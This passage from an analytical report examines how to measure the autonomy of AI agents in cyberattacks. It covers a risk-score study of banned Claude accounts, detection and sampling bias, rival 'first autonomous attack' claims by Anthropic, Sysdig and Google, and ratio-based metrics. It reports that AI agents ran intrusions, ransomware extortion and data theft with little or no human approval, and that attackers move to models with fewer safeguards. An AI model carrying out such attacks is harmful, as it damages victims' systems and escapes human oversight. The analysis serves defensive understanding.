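The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second, an increase of 22.6 percentage points. If each half contained about 416 accounts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points, so the two groups almost certainly differed.

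It is harder to tell how much the typical account changed. When many scores lie close to a cut-off, a small general rise moves many of them above it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points out of 100 would be enough to raise the share of accounts above the cut-off from 33.5 to 56.1 percent.

Other measures changed little. The median account used Claude for 16 ATT&CK techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Activity shifted slightly towards work inside victims' networks. Searches for user accounts there became 8.9 percent more frequent and automated removal of data 6.2 percent more frequent, while the development of tools fell by 12 percent. Over the whole year, only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude to move between systems in a victim's network. Those 54 had an average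 score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The score could rise while the number of techniques stayed flat because the correlation between them was only 0.27. The number of techniques therefore accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in scores (0.27 squared).

### Why the score is not an autonomy share

None of the three components measures how much of a campaign an agent performed or decided. The two invented accounts below show how far risk and autonomy can diverge.

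| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled attacker breaks into a hospital with Claude Code and approves every command | 30 | 30 | 28 | 88 |
| A novice leaves an agent alone for a week to collect material from public websites | 8 | 25 | 3 | 36 |

The agent in the second row had far more freedom, but the first account scores more than twice as high.

The vulnerability component comes closest to measuring autonomy, since it gives the most points for coding agents and for access through other software. But it gives those points because these kinds of access could automate actions, whether or not the user let them do so. It also does little to distinguish between attackers, because 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code.

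GTG-1002 scored the full 100 points, although its operators chose every target and approved the move to each new stage. The score is therefore not an autonomy share, because a share of 100 would mean the operators had done nothing.

The rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent is evidence that the accounts Anthropic caught became more dangerous. It may also reflect greater autonomy, because agents can make the most choices when working inside a live network, but the study didn't measure autonomy directly.

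### Better detection as an explanation

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. To see how large that contribution could be, suppose 1,000 malicious accounts were active in each half of the year, and 500 of them were low-risk both times.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts caught | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Medium-risk or higher accounts caught | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
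| Share of caught accounts at medium risk or higher | 33% | 56% |

These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce the published rise, even though the attackers didn't change at all.

The timing makes some effect of this kind likely. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, near the start of the study's second half, and responded by improving the software that flags malicious cyber activity. It also began developing early detection for autonomous attacks. Both steps would tend to catch more of the riskier accounts.

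Guru and colleagues respond that they also saw more users, including some with little skill, asking Claude for help inside networks. That evidence comes from the same banned accounts, so better detection could have affected it too. But detection could explain the whole rise in the example only if Anthropic had become two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts within six months and no better at catching the others. It seems more likely that detection explains part of the rise and attackers' behaviour explains the rest.

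The choice of accounts could also matter, because the study includes only those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. An agent that runs hundreds of commands leaves more detail than a person who asks a chatbot three questions, so the sample probably overrepresents agents. This would affect the trend only if the bias grew over the year.

Anthropic has since adjusted its detection to look for the techniques that go with high scores. A repeat of the study on accounts banned next year could therefore find higher average scores even if attackers behave exactly as before.

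### Why public cases are a skewed sample

Companies publish the cases they find striking, and Anthropic says it did so in its September 2026 collection. The number of attacks examined also matters. Suppose a constant one in 1,000 attacks is highly autonomous. Investigators who examine 500 attacks have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one such case, and those who examine 5,000 have a chance of over 99 percent. A first report of a highly autonomous attack could therefore result from a larger search, even if such attacks have not become more common.

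Increases in the number of attacks are similarly hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they could come from AI assistance or from improved detection. It cites a 23 percent increase in attempts to steal login details, but judges that AI's contribution to the growth in this kind of theft appears limited.

Providers also see only the use of their own models. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Claude Fable or Mythos, its more capable models, and Anthropic attributes this partly to their safeguards. Attackers who want an agent to work without interference may switch to a model with fewer safeguards or run one on their own computer. If the most autonomous campaigns move away from commercial providers, those providers' logs could show autonomy levelling off while it continues to rise elsewhere.

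Many campaigns are never discovered. Expert Insights reports that Gambit could study the Mexican breach because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online. Unit 42 learned of an agent's failed attempts only because the agent exposed its own logs. When an agent fails quietly, people have little reason to investigate, so the public cases probably overstate how often agents succeed.

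According to TechRadar, Google's analysts expect today's noisy agent operations to become stealthier as people become less involved. If that happens, investigators could detect fewer autonomous attacks even as the actual number rises.

The same company may change its method from one report to the next. Anthropic gave no share when it described the extortion case in August 2025. It used a percentage of tactical work in November 2025, a risk score in June 2026, and a range of positions from engineering assistant to unattended jobs in September 2026. No two of these methods produce figures that can be put in one series.

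### Claims to a "first"

Three companies have announced a first in autonomous attacks. The wording of each claim limits what it covers.

| Date | Company | What it called a first | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | A cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" | Chose the targets and approved each new stage |
| July 2026 | Sysdig | "Agentic ransomware", with a model driving the extortion "end-to-end" | Chose the victim, set up the servers and probably supplied a password |
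| November 2026 | Google | Fully automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Set up the system; their part in choosing victims and using the data is unknown |

Anthropic's claim depends on the words "largely" and "at scale". A small attack with no human involvement wouldn't contradict it, and neither would a large one in which people did half the work.

Sysdig's claim concerns one type of crime, and Clark acknowledged to CyberScoop that a human had set up the attack and chosen the victim. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports an objection from Aaron Walton of the security company Expel that a human operator still directs the model. Clark and Walton agree that a human was involved but disagree about whether that matters to the label "fully agentic". A few weeks earlier, Sysdig had also called the theft of the internal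 database the first AI-driven intrusion its own team had recorded.

Google's claim, as Vanderlee described it to Information Age, covers the steps from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access, but not what happens afterwards. Several headlines were broader. The Free Press Journal, for instance, refers to the "first fully autonomous AI-powered cyberattack".

Google had announced a different first in the spring. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to use a flaw that has no fix yet) that Google believed AI had helped to develop. This claim is about how someone made the exploit, so it would hold even if a person then used it entirely by hand.

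The *International AI Safety Report* used a stricter standard in February 2026, when it stated that "fully autonomous end-to-end attacks" had not been reported. It described an attack as running from gathering information and identifying a target to achieving the attacker's objective, and by that standard it classed the GTG-1002 campaign as semi-autonomous. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

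In September 2026, after Sysdig's claim, Google similarly said it had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Google may have been referring only to attacks it had seen itself, or it may have thought that a campaign didn't qualify if a human chose the victim. It therefore wasn't necessarily rejecting Sysdig's account.

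The February statement no longer accurately describes how far attackers have automated their work, but neither JADEPUFFER nor exploit_agent is a clear counterexample. People chose JADEPUFFER's victim, and nobody has shown that exploit_agent's operator let the system choose victims and use the stolen data.

One reason for the statement has weakened. The report explained that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks, partly because they failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Four months later, JADEPUFFER recovered from several unrelated errors. This shows that agents can sometimes recover during an attack on a live system, though a single attack can't show that they now do so reliably.

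Asking the same narrow question about each case, such as whether a person had to approve the break-in, is more informative than comparing the labels. In GTG-1002, in 2025, a person did have to approve it. In the attacks that NorForge observed and in exploit_agent, both in the second half of 2026, it appears that nobody had to, although for exploit_agent this is inferred from the system's design. For JADEPUFFER, nobody outside the operation knows, because Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions. These cases suggest that some attackers have dropped an approval step that an earlier group kept, though others may have gone without it in 2025 and not been noticed.

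### The ceiling on percentages

Even a consistently measured series of shares would be misleading near the top of the scale. A rise in the agent's share from 80 to 90 percent halves the human share, from 20 to 10 percent. A rise from 98 to 99 percent also halves the human share, but it appears as an increase of one point instead of ten.

The number of agent actions for each human action has no such ceiling. If s is the agent's share of all actions, then:

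agent actions per human action = s ÷ (1 − s)

| Agent's share | Human actions in every 1,000 | Agent actions per human action |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 95% | 50 | 19 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 |

The human's share of the work matters because it limits how many campaigns one person can run. Suppose an operator can perform 200 actions a day and each campaign takes 1,000. If the AI agent performs 80 percent of the actions, the operator can run one campaign a day. At 90 percent they can run two, and at 99 percent they can run 20.

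Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 looks less precise on this scale. If the unit is actions, 80 to 90 percent means four to nine agent actions per human action. A second campaign could involve half as much human work as the first and still fall within the same range.

Measuring the agent's hours of work per instruction also reveals changes that its percentage share understates. If an operator spends ten minutes reviewing a two-hour run, the agent accounts for 92 percent of the combined time. If the operator spends ten minutes reviewing a 23-hour run, the agent accounts for 99 percent. The share rises by seven points, while the time the agent works alone grows more than elevenfold.

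These ratios are more sensitive to missing records than percentages are. Suppose investigators count ten human actions in 1,000, then discover that the operator carried out another ten that they had credited to the agent. The agent's share drops only from 99 to 98 percent, but the number of agent actions per human action drops from 99 to 49. A handful of lost messages could therefore make the ratio appear to double from one campaign to the next.

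### Tests under controlled conditions

Controlled tests avoid many of these problems because every model gets the same task and the testers keep a full record. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps and counts how many each new model completes without human help. This count measures what a model can do, but the model's use in crime also depends on whether attackers can get access to it, whether they want to hand over control to it, and whether defenders respond.
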